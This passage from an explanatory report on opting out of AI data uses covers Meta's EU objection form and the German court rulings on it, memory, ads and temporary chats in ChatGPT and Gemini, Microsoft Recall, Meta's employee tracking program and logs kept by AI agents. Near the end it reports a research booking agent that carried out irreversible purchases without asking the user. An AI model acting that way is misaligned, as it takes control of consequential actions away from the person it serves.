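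People who would have refused but missed the notice have the best complaint. Anthropic's pop-up made everyone answer, which reduced their number but didn't help people who clicked through without reading. GitHub and Atlassian used the data of anyone who missed the change. A programmer who discovered GitHub's setting in July could stop further use, but by then GitHub had been free to train on more than two months of her work.

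A company could avoid most of this by combining Anthropic's deadline with Apple's screen, so that everyone has to answer and neither answer is preselected. It would get less data than from a silent default, and probably more than from a setting that people have to find and turn on. Apple is best placed to show how much less, since millions of people have presumably answered its question, but it hasn't published the results.

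## Meta's objection form in Europe

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, took more than a year to start training AI on European users' posts because regulators and campaigners opposed its first attempt. Like GitHub and Atlassian, it made taking part the default, but anyone who doesn't want to take part has to send Meta an objection form instead of changing a setting.

### From the first plan to the start of training

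In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that it wanted to train its Llama language models on adults' public posts. It emailed users in June and planned to start training on June 26. Meta argued that the models needed European data to learn the continent's "languages, geography and cultural references", according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. The campaign group noyb complained to 11 national regulators.

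People could already object in 2024 if they found out how. In *AI hot mess*, the law professor Pesch (2025) calls Meta's email cryptic and says Meta hid the form so well in its apps' privacy settings that content creators and news outlets published step-by-step guides. The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner (2024), who supervises Meta's German office, also published directions.

The DPC raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan that same month. After Europe's regulators agreed on a joint opinion about AI training, Meta came back with a revised version. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta gave users longer notice, made the form easier to use, and made sure it worked inside the apps and in every European country. The 2024 form presumably fell short on these points.

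In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), published on April 14, Meta announced a new plan to train its AI on adults' public posts and comments, and on people's chats with its chatbot, Meta AI. The plan excluded private messages between friends and family, and public content from the accounts of under-18s. Training began on May 27. Meta relied on legitimate interest rather than consent as its legal basis.

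### Notice, form and confirmation

According to a later judgment of the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025), Meta had notified all users by the end of April, in its apps and by email, with a link to the form. In the email, Meta explained that it would use everything a person had shared publicly since creating the account. Someone who received the notice on April 30 had 27 days to object before training started.

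Facebook and Instagram each had an objection form, which people could open on the web or in the app, according to the Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025). The form was short and had an optional box for reasons. Making reasons optional was more lenient than Article 21 of the GDPR, under which people are expected to give personal grounds.

Meta then confirmed the objection in a pop-up or by email, and the commissioner considered it effective from that point. The email gave people dated evidence of their refusal, which the ChatGPT users who found their switch back on did not have.

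One objection covers all the accounts linked in Meta's Accounts Centre, but a person must object separately for each unlinked account. Someone who objects on Facebook but forgets an old, unlinked Instagram account leaves its public photos available for training.

### What an objection covers

| Material | Can the person keep it out of later training? |
|---|---|
| Their own public posts, including old ones | Yes |
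| Their posts that Meta has already used in training | Not from existing models, only from later training |
| Their chats with Meta AI | Yes, according to the form in September 2025; the Hamburg commissioner had written in May that they couldn't |
| Photos and posts about them on other people's accounts | Only if the account holder objects, or removes the content or makes it private |
| Content about them on the pages of schools, clubs and companies | Not by objecting, because these pages have no objection form |
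| Information about them from websites or data that Meta has licensed | Through a separate form, which asks for more details and supporting documents |

Meta's objection form goes further than OpenAI's opt-out in one respect, because it also keeps a person's old posts, even those from ten years ago, out of future training sets. The posts stay on Facebook.

The text that Pesch found on Meta's site on September 20, 2025 gave people the right to object to the use of their "interactions with AI at Meta features". Either Meta had widened the form over the summer or the Hamburg commissioner had misunderstood it. People who read only the commissioner's advice from May would still think that they can't object to the use of their chats.

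Meta may train on a private message if anyone in the chat shares it with Meta's AI, even though the sender doesn't control that. Pesch reads Meta's privacy policy as broad enough to cover, for example, a voice message transcribed automatically for the recipient without the sender's knowledge.

The largest gap is that an objection doesn't cover other people's accounts. If a woman in Bremen objects, Meta can still train on pictures of her in her brother's public album. The Hamburg commissioner suggests asking the account holder to object or asking for the content to be deleted. Her brother's objection would protect the album, but neither of them can object for the kindergarten whose public page shows her son. Meta can also train on pictures of her grandmother, who has never had a Facebook account, in other people's public posts. The separate form for people without accounts covers material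 that Meta gets from elsewhere.

### Late and repeated objections

Meta said that people could object at any time, but the Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet 2025) complained in a letter that the company was treating May 27 as a deadline, though Article 21 sets none. Both descriptions are fair, because the form stayed open but Meta can't remove a post's influence from a model that has already learned from it. An objection made in July therefore applied only to later training.

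People do not have to object again for each new round of training. Meta promised in April 2025 to honor the objections it had received in 2024, and in September it stated on its site that people who had objected did not need to submit another request. The site also showed users if their account already had an objection on record.

There are exceptions, which may be where the idea of repeated objections comes from. The Hamburg commissioner advised people who had objected in 2024 without receiving a confirmation to object again. A new or unlinked account also needs its own objection.

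In October 2026, *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) reported that new Meta terms would let the company gather users' data for AI, and that people in the EU and UK could object to certain uses "for now". Meta's 2025 promise concerned the training it had described at that time, so anyone who objected then may want to check whether the objection also covers the new uses.

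### Whether Meta obeys objections

The best public evidence that the form works comes from a court case, and it isn't strong. A Meta product manager stated that the ways of objecting worked, apart from the usual error rates. The opposing consumer organization described cases in which they had failed, but the judges thought these too few to cast doubt on the system. Pesch points out that the manager's statement did not meet German law's formal requirements for a sworn statement. It also covered only the present, so it doesn't show whether Meta had correctly recorded the objections sent in 2024.

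Even if the form works perfectly, Meta could receive objections without filtering the objectors' posts out of each training set. The DPC required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards worked. If the report covers filtering, it could show whether Meta does this, but the DPC did not promise in its statement to publish it.

### noyb's survey

Ten weeks after training began, noyb (2025) published a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, which it had commissioned from the Gallup Institute. Almost 75% had heard of Meta's plans, and 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI training.

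The first figure is high, but it doesn't measure how many people saw Meta's notice. Regulators, consumer organizations and newspapers had all publicized the plans, so people could have heard of them without opening the email. Knowing about the training also doesn't mean knowing about the form, and Malki and colleagues found a wide gap between the two among British chatbot users.

The 7% are people who actively want the training. The other 93% don't necessarily object, because many probably don't mind either way.

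noyb had a stake in the result. It had sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on May 14 and was considering a class action. Meta rejected the letter, maintaining that it was "fully compliant" with EU data protection rules, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta takes on European digital rights watchdog over user data* (2025). noyb presented the survey as evidence on a legal point, namely whether users could reasonably expect the training. For that purpose the figures cut both ways. A person can expect something without wanting it, and if three-quarters of users have heard of the plan, Meta can argue that they knew what would happen to their new posts. It is a weaker argument for posts from 2012.

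The survey is also relevant to noyb's claim that Meta could have asked for consent. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, argued that consent from 10% of Meta's roughly 400 million European users would be enough, according to Arab News' *Meta faces row over plan to use European data for AI*. If the German figure of 7% held across Europe, about 28 million people would be willing, fewer than the 40 million Schrems considered enough. More might agree if asked, and 28 million is still a very large group. Meta would reply that it wants dialects, local knowledge and regional humor, and that 7% of the users who speak a small language may not be many people.

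### The Cologne ruling

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer organization in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, applied on May 12, 2025 for an injunction to block the training. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused on May 23, four days before Meta's start date.

Before weighing the two sides' interests, the judges had to decide whether Meta's interest was real and whether it needed the data. They accepted its commercial interest in an AI assistant adapted to regional habits. They also accepted that it needed the data, since Meta had credibly shown that it had examined alternatives such as synthetic data and found them less suitable, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

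Weighing the interests was harder, because the judges held that users could expect AI training only on what they had posted since June 26, 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. They still sided with Meta, largely because users could object or make their old posts private. It also helped Meta that the posts were already public and that the company removes direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers before training.

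Meta's legal case therefore depended a good deal on the form. If Meta had made it as hard to find as it was in 2024, the case for using a decade of old posts would have been much weaker. The judges considered about six weeks long enough for users to decide whether to object, and noted that those who were unsure could object.

They acknowledged that none of this helps people who appear on someone else's account. The GDPR also generally bans using sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, unless an exception like explicit consent applies. The court held that, for AI training, the ban applies to third parties' data only once they ask for its removal. Pesch objects that Meta gives people no way to refuse the use of what other accounts share about them. Most of these people don't know that the posts exist.

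Supporters of the ruling sometimes leave out its limits. The judges reviewed the case quickly, and Meta only had to show that its account of the facts was more likely than not. They did not rule on chats with Meta AI, because the consumer organization had limited its application to public posts. The decision is final in the urgent proceedings, but either side could still bring a full case, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*.

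Lawyers disagree about the quality of the ruling. Freshfields (2025), a business law firm, wrote that the court "convincingly dismissed" the application. Pesch calls the reasoning fundamentally flawed. She spoke to two people who attended the hearing, one of them from the consumer organization's side. They told her that the judges had indicated there, the day before the ruling, that part of Meta's plan was clearly unlawful because it combined data from Facebook and Instagram, which EU competition rules for large platforms restrict. The DPC had published its favorable statement the night before the hearing. Pesch concedes that judges may change their minds, but the speed of the change made her wonder about outside pressure.

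Hamburg's commissioner had announced at the hearing that he would take urgent steps against Meta in Germany. After the judgment, he dropped the plan in favor of a consistent European position.

### A second court

A Dutch foundation, SOMI, tried again on June 27, 2025, a month after training had started. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court rejected its application on August 12 without deciding whether the training was lawful. The judges reasoned that SOMI had known of the plan since April and so could no longer claim the matter was urgent.

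But in the same judgment, the judges also thought that the training very probably broke the GDPR's rules on sensitive data where public posts mention people who have no account. Meta had told them that its model was extremely unlikely to output personal data about private individuals, but not that this was impossible. From this they inferred that the model, and therefore its training data, must contain such data.

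These remarks contradict the Cologne court on third parties, whom the objection form leaves out. But they were not needed for the outcome and were not binding, so the law on third parties remained unsettled after both cases.

Legislators may decide part of the dispute first. In October 2026, the EU member states backed a GDPR amendment that noyb calls "digital expropriation". The amendment would keep the weighing of interests, so the quality of an objection form would still matter.

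### Outside Europe

Meta does not offer Americans a comparable form. The company said in April 2025 that it was training its models for Europe the same way it had for other regions since launch, but the form came out of its dealings with European regulators. An American who wants to keep future posts out of training apparently has to stop making them public.

Brazil's case shows how much the details of Meta's objection process depend on regulators. Brazil's data protection authority suspended Meta's policy change in 2024, even though Brazilians could object. The regulator's technical report found that they had to go through eight steps to reach the form, while users in the EU did not, according to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024). Brazil's privacy law resembles the GDPR, so legal requirements don't easily explain the difference.

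Pesch harshly criticizes almost everything else but gives Meta some credit for announcing the training and letting people object, which gave European users more say than they had with its rivals. Users of X, for example, mostly learned from a viral post that X was using their posts to train Grok.

### Chats and advertising

In October 2025 Meta announced a second use for people's chats with its chatbot, Meta AI. From December 16 it would use them to help choose the posts and ads those people see. Someone who asks about hiking trails may then get ads for boots. Meta excluded some sensitive subjects, including health, religion and politics, but gave users no way to refuse the practice as a whole. The practice did not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea at launch.

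People can still adjust their ad preferences, for example to see fewer ads on a topic, but this doesn't stop Meta from using the chats.

Ad targeting is a more personal use of data than AI training because it works only if Meta connects a chat to the person who wrote it. Before training, Meta removes names and phone numbers, and one person's posts are a tiny part of what the model learns from. Yet a German user can refuse the training with a short form. An American can't refuse either use and has to avoid Meta AI to be sure a conversation is kept out of both.

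## Memory and personalization in Gemini and ChatGPT

Like Meta's ad targeting, chatbot memory works only if the company links chats to the person who wrote them, but memory is more useful to that person. Someone with a nut allergy, for example, doesn't have to mention it every time they ask for a recipe. Google and OpenAI both let people refuse memory, but refusing it completely takes several separate steps.

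### Three kinds of memory

Software outside the model gives a chatbot its memory by storing information about the user and adding the relevant parts to a new conversation before the model answers. ChatGPT and Gemini get this information in three ways.

Saved facts are short notes that OpenAI stores separately from the chats. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* gives the example of a kindergarten teacher with 25 students who prefers 50-minute lessons. People can ask ChatGPT to save a note, and it also saves some without being asked.

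Retrieval means searching a person's earlier chats for anything relevant to the current question. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT does this only when it is likely to improve an answer. On some plans it can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

An inferred profile is a description of a person that software builds from many conversations. Google uses the term "personalised insights", and the newer version of ChatGPT's memory continually updates a broad summary. A profile can include things the person never stated. Kochar and colleagues built a demonstration search assistant and ran eight ordinary searches on it, including ones about the side effects of metformin (a diabetes drug) and signs of anxiety. The resulting profile covered the user's health, finances, housing, mental health and job status.

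The researchers designed the assistant to do this, so its behavior isn't evidence of what Google or OpenAI infers, but it does show why profiles are hard to erase. Deleting the metformin search wouldn't help if the profile already listed diabetes or if the assistant could infer it from other searches.

### Four different refusals

Suppose the teacher from the earlier example tells a chatbot about her divorce and later regrets it. She has four options, each with a different effect.

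| What she does | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Turns memory off | It stops personalizing answers from memory, but her chats remain | It stops personalizing answers from past chats, but Google still saves them and may train on them |
| Deletes the remembered fact | It stops using that memory, but the original chat remains | She can remove the fact from her memory summary, but the original chat remains |
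| Deletes the chat | OpenAI deletes it within 30 days, with exceptions, but a saved memory made from it remains | It stops using the chat to personalize answers, but Google keeps any copy that reviewers have seen for up to three years |
| Refuses training | OpenAI stops training on new chats, and memory works as before | Google stops training on new chats and stops adding them to her history, so memory has nothing new to use |

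OpenAI tells people who want ChatGPT to forget something to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first mentioned it. To remove her divorce, the teacher should then check her memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. If she has connected Gmail and emailed her lawyer about the divorce, ChatGPT could pick it up again from there. OpenAI may keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

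ChatGPT's memory controls are easy to misread. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject but deletes nothing. Some accounts have separate switches for past chats and saved memories. If a user turns off the switch for past chats, OpenAI deletes within 30 days what ChatGPT learned from them, but turning off saved memories doesn't delete them.

She also can't fully check the result, because ChatGPT's memory summary can leave out details that ChatGPT still uses, and the list of sources below an answer may be incomplete. If the divorce is missing from both, that is some evidence that ChatGPT isn't using it, but not proof.

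While the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on, OpenAI may train on ChatGPT's memories as well as on the chats. If the teacher deletes the chat but not the saved memory, the divorce can still end up in training data.

Even with memory off, OpenAI allows ChatGPT to use limited context from old conversations in rare, high-risk situations to make its answers safer. That exception seems reasonable, though outsiders can't check how rare those situations are.

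In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a Privacy Center that brings together information about chats, memory, data use and connected apps, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). It should help people find the controls, but it only links to them, so the teacher would still have to go through each one.

### Gemini's Keep Activity setting

In August 2025, Google announced in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* that it was renaming "Gemini Apps Activity", the setting that controls both saved chats and training, to "Keep Activity". It also said it would start using a sample of uploaded files and photos to improve its services. Google left the setting off for people who had already turned it off.

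The new name describes chat history, the half of the setting that people want, but like "Improve the model for everyone", it doesn't mention training.

Besides losing their history, people who turn Keep Activity off lose some features. According to Google, Gemini can then no longer use connected apps such as Google Workspace, or carry out tasks in a remote browser. Turning the setting back on restores Gemini's access to every app that was connected before. Someone who turns it on briefly, perhaps to use one feature, may not realize that Gemini can read their email again.

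Even with the setting off, sending feedback gives Google the last 24 hours of the person's chats, along with any files or connected-app data in them. A complaint about a bad recipe could therefore include a medical question from the same morning. Feedback to OpenAI covers a single conversation. Google may also turn chats into anonymized data to improve its services, whatever the person's Gemini settings.

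Gemini users can turn memory off and keep their chat history, although Google may then still train on the chats. Many people would probably prefer the opposite, memory without training. Christakis found that Gemini doesn't offer this outside the UK and the European Economic Area, because its memory relies on saved chats. ChatGPT does offer it, so there is no technical reason to tie memory to training.

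The closest a Gemini user can get is to leave Keep Activity on and use temporary chats for anything sensitive. This works only if they know in advance which conversations will be sensitive.

### Why some deleted Gemini chats survive

Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside reviewers see them, so deleting the account's activity doesn't delete the reviewers' copy. If a reviewer read the teacher's chat in November 2026 and she deleted it in December, Google could keep that copy until late 2029, along with related data such as her language, device type and location information.

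She can avoid this by deleting a chat before anyone reviews it, but she can't tell whether she was in time. Turning off Keep Activity stops reviews meant to improve the product, but only for future chats.

### Phone, Messages and WhatsApp

In July 2025 Google changed how Gemini works with the Phone, Messages and WhatsApp apps on Android. Google wrote in its notice that Gemini could help people use these apps "whether your Gemini Apps Activity is on or off" (quoted by Mireshghallah and Li, 2025, in *Position*). They say the change automatically gave Gemini access to data from the three apps, and conclude that it further eroded users' control.

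On its current privacy page, Google distinguishes between using an app through Gemini and saving the conversation about it. With Keep Activity off, a person can still ask Gemini to text their sister. Google keeps that request for 72 hours and doesn't train on it unless the person sends feedback. Gemini processes call and message logs, contacts and device information to choose the right app and contact. Anyone who doesn't want this can disconnect the calling and messaging apps in a separate menu.

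Both accounts have some merit. People who refuse training no longer have to give up sending messages through Gemini, though they still have to give up Workspace. But some people had probably turned activity off to keep Gemini away from their messages, and the setting came to do less than they thought without any action on their part. Google could have left the apps disconnected for everyone who had activity off, then asked whether to connect them the first time a person tried to send a message.

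By default, Google may also copy up to 90 days of saved calling and messaging requests into the Gemini activity of people who used the older Google Assistant.

### Ads in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. They appear on the Free plan and the cheaper paid plan, Go, but not on the more expensive plans or for users OpenAI identifies as under 18. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and advertisers receive only totals such as views and clicks.

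Christakis found that personalized ads are on by default in ChatGPT and, where memory is also on, draw on past chats and stored memories. Someone who leaves memory on so that ChatGPT will remember a nut allergy therefore also makes that memory available for choosing ads, unless they turn off ad personalization separately. OpenAI does keep ads away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics.

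The controls have two levels. Suppose the teacher mentions in March that she is training for a marathon, and in June asks for help packing for a trip. With everything on, she might see an ad for running shoes. If she turns off only "Past chats and memory", ChatGPT no longer uses the March chat to choose ads, but it can still use her history with ads. If she turns off "Personalize ads", she will still see ads, but OpenAI will choose them based on the current chat, so she is more likely to see one for a suitcase.

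To avoid ads altogether, a user can either pay for a more expensive plan or stay on the Free plan with fewer messages and no access to some tools, such as image generation. Temporary chats don't show ads. Personalized ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

OpenAI offers more choice here than Meta does in the United States. Refusing memory may also carry over to ads. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* reports that the switch for using past chats was grayed out because memory was off on the account.

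Kochar and colleagues report that advertisers can also send data to OpenAI by putting its measurement code on their websites. The code sends OpenAI information about page views and purchases. Observations in Chrome for Android suggest that OpenAI could link this activity to a signed-in person's ChatGPT account. OpenAI's assurance that advertisers never see chats is about data going from OpenAI to advertisers.

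### Temporary and incognito chats

Temporary modes are the simplest way to refuse memory for a single conversation. All of them keep the chat out of the person's history, but Perplexity still stores a copy for 24 hours, Google for 72 hours, Anthropic for 30 days and OpenAI for up to 30 days.

The difference in how long companies keep these chats matters if someone breaks into a company's systems or a court orders it to preserve what it has. A person who has one such chat every day would have up to 30 stored at OpenAI or Anthropic at any time, three at Google and one at Perplexity.

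OpenAI and Google both give safety as a reason for keeping copies, but neither explains why it needs to keep them for as long as it does. Google's period is a tenth of OpenAI's 30-day maximum. OpenAI's investigations of misuse may take longer, but the gap at least suggests that OpenAI could have chosen a shorter period.

Since August 27, 2026, people starting a temporary chat in ChatGPT have been able to choose between "Personalized", which lets ChatGPT use existing memories, and "Unpersonalized", which doesn't. They make the choice before sending the first message. The default is unpersonalized, according to OpenAI, and neither version creates new memories.

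According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, people can now also save a temporary chat. A saved chat becomes a regular chat under their usual memory and training settings, even if it started as unpersonalized. Someone who used a temporary chat to discuss a diagnosis, then saved it to show their doctor, could find ChatGPT mentioning the diagnosis a month later.

Locked chats, which OpenAI introduced in October 2026, use a PIN to hide a conversation from other people who use the same device. They are easy to confuse with temporary chats, but locking a chat doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps it or whether the company may train on it. ChatGPT doesn't use new messages in a locked chat to personalize other conversations, but anything it remembered before the person locked the chat stays in memory.

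Christakis thinks no existing consumer mode is strong enough for conversations about health or grief. He proposes a "Sealed Mode" with no training or advertising, separate personalization, strict retention limits, minimal human review and encryption that restricts what the company itself can read. He argues that it could work at scale but acknowledges that his recommendations need testing. Encryption would be the most valuable part, because people would not have to rely entirely on the company's promises.

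### Testing whether a chatbot has forgotten

Outsiders can't easily find out whether a company trained on a chat, but they can test memory because it affects the chatbot's later answers. The audits described earlier relied on documents and settings, so they don't show whether deleted memories still influence those answers. Kochar and colleagues built an assistant that discards each session on request and recalls nothing from it later. Their work shows that such a control is feasible, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT's or Gemini's controls work.

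A useful test would start with new accounts that have no files or connected apps. On half of them, researchers would tell the chatbot something unusual, such as that the user keeps alpacas. They would check that it brings up alpacas when asked for weekend plans, then delete the memory and the chat, wait 30 days and ask again. On the other half, they would never mention alpacas, to see how often the chatbot brings them up by chance. The researchers should repeat the test with memory turned off but nothing deleted, because a promise to stop using memories is different from a promise to delete them.

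If alpacas appeared after deletion in several of the first group's answers and none of the second group's, the deletion would have failed. Finding no mentions would be less conclusive, because even with none in 40 independent answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. Detecting subtler effects would take far more answers. For example, a chatbot that had supposedly forgotten someone was vegetarian might still suggest slightly fewer steak restaurants.

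### Should memory start switched on?

When Google introduced personalization from past chats in 2025, it turned the setting on by default to give people more relevant answers. OpenAI doesn't say on its memory page whether memory is on by default in new personal accounts, but it said in its original announcement that people could turn memory off at any time, which suggests that it was on by default.

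The argument for this default is that memory is useless to people who never turn it on, and few would look for the setting. The pension studies support the second point because they showed that an opt-in can miss many people who would be happy to take part.

However, companies have less reason to turn on memory by default than training. They can argue that a training set drawn only from volunteers would be skewed, but one person's memory works just as well if everyone else refuses. Someone who turns memory on after a year also loses little, because ChatGPT can build new memories from the chats still in their history. A company could therefore wait to ask until memory would clearly help, such as when someone mentions an allergy for the second time.

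In September 2026, OpenAI changed the default for new connections to ChatGPT's Health feature. For people who haven't changed their settings, ChatGPT can now use connected health data without asking each time. OpenAI justified the change by saying that more than 70% of Health users already allowed this. Observed choices are a better reason for a default than a general claim about relevance, but these users were willing to connect their health records in the first place, and the new default also applies to new users who would have chosen differently. The figure also suggests that asking doesn't make the feature useless, since most people agree when they have a choice.

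Sensitive information is the best reason to ask users first. Gemini may use sensitive details from past chats to personalize its answers. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, which Christakis cites, 45% thought chatbot companies should never store health-related information. OpenAI turns its newer memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, where its agreement on protecting patient data doesn't cover the feature. That default doesn't apply to personal accounts, where a patient might describe the same symptoms.

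The case for using memory in ads by default is much weaker. Memory gives users better answers, but better-targeted ads mainly benefit OpenAI and the advertiser. OpenAI already has a separate switch for using memory in ads, so it could leave memory on by default and turn that switch off.

Google could help settle how much the use of memory depends on the default setting. It relies on consent for Memory in the EU and the UK, so it should know what share of people there agree when asked. It could compare that with the share of Canadians or Americans who leave memory on.

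## Agents and tools that record the user's activity

Chatbot memory draws on what a person types into a chat. Other tools record what people do on their computers, such as the pages they read and the keys they press. AI agents also record their own work, and the person using them may not be able to see the record or turn off the recording.

### Microsoft Recall

Recall is a Windows feature that periodically saves searchable pictures of the screen, called snapshots. Someone who remembers a blue sofa but not which shop sold it can type "blue sofa" and find the page again. Recall runs only on Copilot+ PCs, newer computers with a chip for running AI models. It doesn't record audio or continuous video.

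When Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, it planned to turn the feature on by default. Critics soon found that Recall left passwords, financial details and other private data in unprotected text files. Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, published on June 7, changed the default so that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on during setup. Users would also have to enroll in Windows Hello, which checks a face, fingerprint or PIN, and prove they were present before searching their snapshots.

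Microsoft planned to release Recall on June 18, 2024. It postponed it to October and then again, according to ITPro's *Third time lucky?*, and began the general roll-out in April 2025. In May 2026 Microsoft still described Recall as an opt-in preview. Users can pause it, exclude particular apps and websites, and delete snapshots. A taskbar icon shows when Recall is saving something, according to SecurityWeek.

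Recall's snapshots stay on the computer and are not shared with Microsoft or the machine's other users, according to Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*. People who refuse Recall can therefore check whether their computer is saving snapshots, whereas people who refuse AI training have to trust the company.

People who turn Recall on depend on Windows to protect the snapshots. The developer Vivian Voss considers the encrypted storage solid and no longer accepts the original criticism about readable files. The weak point comes after the user signs in, when Windows has to decrypt snapshots to display them and malicious software may be able to copy them.

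### Testing the filter

Recall has a filter that is supposed to skip passwords, card numbers and identity numbers, but ITPro reports that Recall still saved credit card and social security numbers. In the best-known test, in December 2024, the technology site Tom's Hardware used a preview version with the filter on. Recall saved a card number typed into Notepad and a social security number typed into a loan application form, but it left out the card details on the payment pages of two online shops.

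That test suggests the filter worked better on standard payment pages than on numbers typed in unexpected places, but it was one reviewer's test of an early version and doesn't show how often the filter fails today. People also keep passwords in notes and medical details in emails, so excluding a whole app is safer than relying on the filter. Users have to exclude the app before the sensitive text appears on the screen, or find and delete the snapshots afterwards.

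### Other people's messages

Recall requires permission only from the computer's user. Suppose the teacher from the earlier examples has turned it on and her sister sends her a message about a medical test. Recall can save a picture of that message, and the picture would remain even if the sister had set the message to disappear after a day. The sister has no way to refuse and would probably never know about the picture.

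Signal, an encrypted messaging app, changed its Windows 11 version in May 2025 to keep itself out of Recall. It complained that Microsoft had given app makers no proper way to do this, so it used a Windows feature that streaming services use to stop people from copying films. The Brave browser began blocking Recall by default that July.

Signal's solution also blocks ordinary screenshots and can interfere with software that reads the screen aloud for blind people, so Signal lets users turn it off. The sister's protection therefore depends on a setting on the teacher's computer. Meta's objection form leaves the same gap because it doesn't cover photos that other people post.

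### Meta's employees

In April 2026, Meta started installing software on the work computers of its American employees to collect data for training AI agents. The program, called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on a list of approved apps and websites, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*.

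Meta said it needed the data because its models were good at coding but poor at ordinary computer tasks, such as choosing from dropdown menus. A spokesperson told Roytburg that models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. The company promised safeguards for sensitive content and said it would not use the data for anything else, including performance reviews.

When an employee asked about opting out, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Gmail was on the approved list, and Bosworth suggested that people with concerns might do best not to check personal email at work. Meta did not run the program in Europe, which Platformer attributes to privacy law and worker protections there.

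The software asked for consent, according to heise online's *After protests*. Some employees repeatedly ignored the request, and others found ways to disable the program through their device settings. Going by Bosworth's answer, the consent screen permitted only one response, so clicking it showed that an employee had seen the notice but not that they agreed.

Employees worried that the program would capture passwords, immigration documents and card details, and some feared that Meta was training their replacements. They also complained that it drained their batteries and made heavy use of their home internet connections. Internal documents showed that the program collected data on more than 200 apps and websites and could capture emails, chats and copied text, according to The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked*.

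### What Meta changed

In June 2026, after more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition, Meta let staff pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for a full exemption. In a memo announcing the changes, vice president Stephane Kasriel said Meta had heard that people wanted "more control over when capturing happens", but defended the original privacy protections.

A pause helps an employee who is about to open a bank statement, but it is less useful when a colleague unexpectedly sends a message about a divorce, because the software may already have recorded it. Avoiding the tracking for an eight-hour day would take 16 pauses, if Meta allowed that many in a row. Kasriel's memo didn't set out the criteria for exemptions, though DIGIT reports that remote workers with bandwidth problems could request one. Employees without such problems who simply objected had no assurance of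 getting an exemption.

Around this time Meta also said that strict controls allowed only a few engineers to access the raw data, according to heise online. On June 22 it halted the program because all its staff had been able to access the data. The exposed material included private conversations, performance data and transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly.

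By mid-September, the program was still suspended. Meta had not canceled it but indicated that participation would be optional if it resumed, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures. It is unclear how much the protest contributed to Meta's shift toward optional participation, because the company had offered only pauses and exemptions until the exposure became known. Meta hasn't said whether it trained any models on the data it had already collected.

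Even if the program were optional, employees might feel pressure to join that chatbot users don't feel when they choose a training setting. European law treats consent at work with suspicion because the employer has power over the employee. Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in 2026, and staff who feared for theirs might agree to tracking that they would otherwise refuse. Keeping the program off by default and preventing managers from seeing who had joined would help.

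An employee's consent also wouldn't cover the other people on the screen. The Next Web reported that the program had collected much more data about European staff than Meta had acknowledged. One possible explanation is that the software recorded European colleagues' messages and documents when they appeared on Americans' screens, without running on a European computer.

### The record an agent makes of its own work

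An AI agent completes a task by calling tools, such as a calendar, a search engine or a payment service, and may pass part of the work to other agents. The software that runs it can log each of these steps. Suppose the teacher asks an agent to book a weekend away. The log entries below are invented.

| Time | What the agent called | What it sent |
|---|---|---|
| 20:14:02 | Her calendar | A request for free weekends in March |
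| 20:14:09 | A flight search | Her home city and two dates |
| 20:14:31 | A hotel agent | Her name, the dates and "near the cancer center" |
| 20:15:10 | A payment service | Her card details and the amount |

The log doesn't include her conversation with the agent, but anyone who reads it can infer that she or someone close to her is ill.

She also has good reasons to want a log. If the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong weekend, the log can show whether the agent, the flight search or her own instructions caused the mistake. She may not have approved the purchase herself. Kochar and colleagues built a booking agent with six possible actions, some of which were irreversible or involved passport details. When they let the platform's default settings count as the user's consent, the agent carried out four of the six without asking.

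One proposal is that an agent should create and keep a log only as far as the task needs, unless the user chooses otherwise or the law requires more. This would keep a hotel search from staying on a server for years. But a dispute about a ticket may begin a month after the agent has finished, and under a strict version of the rule the evidence would already be gone. Giving the user a copy and deleting the company's would solve most of this problem.

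Who can limit a log depends on where the agent runs and who set it up. If the agent and its log are on the teacher's own computer, she can delete the log herself. If she uses a travel app that a developer built on Google's Gemini models, the developer controls the logging. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, the project owner can turn logging on or off at any time, and it is on by default for some types of call. Since October 26, 2026, it has also been on by default for another type of call in newly created projects.

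The developer can also choose to share these logs with Google to help improve its models. The teacher cannot prevent this through Google's page, because the project owner controls the setting. She has to rely on the app having its own opt-out and on the developer applying it to the logs shared with Google.

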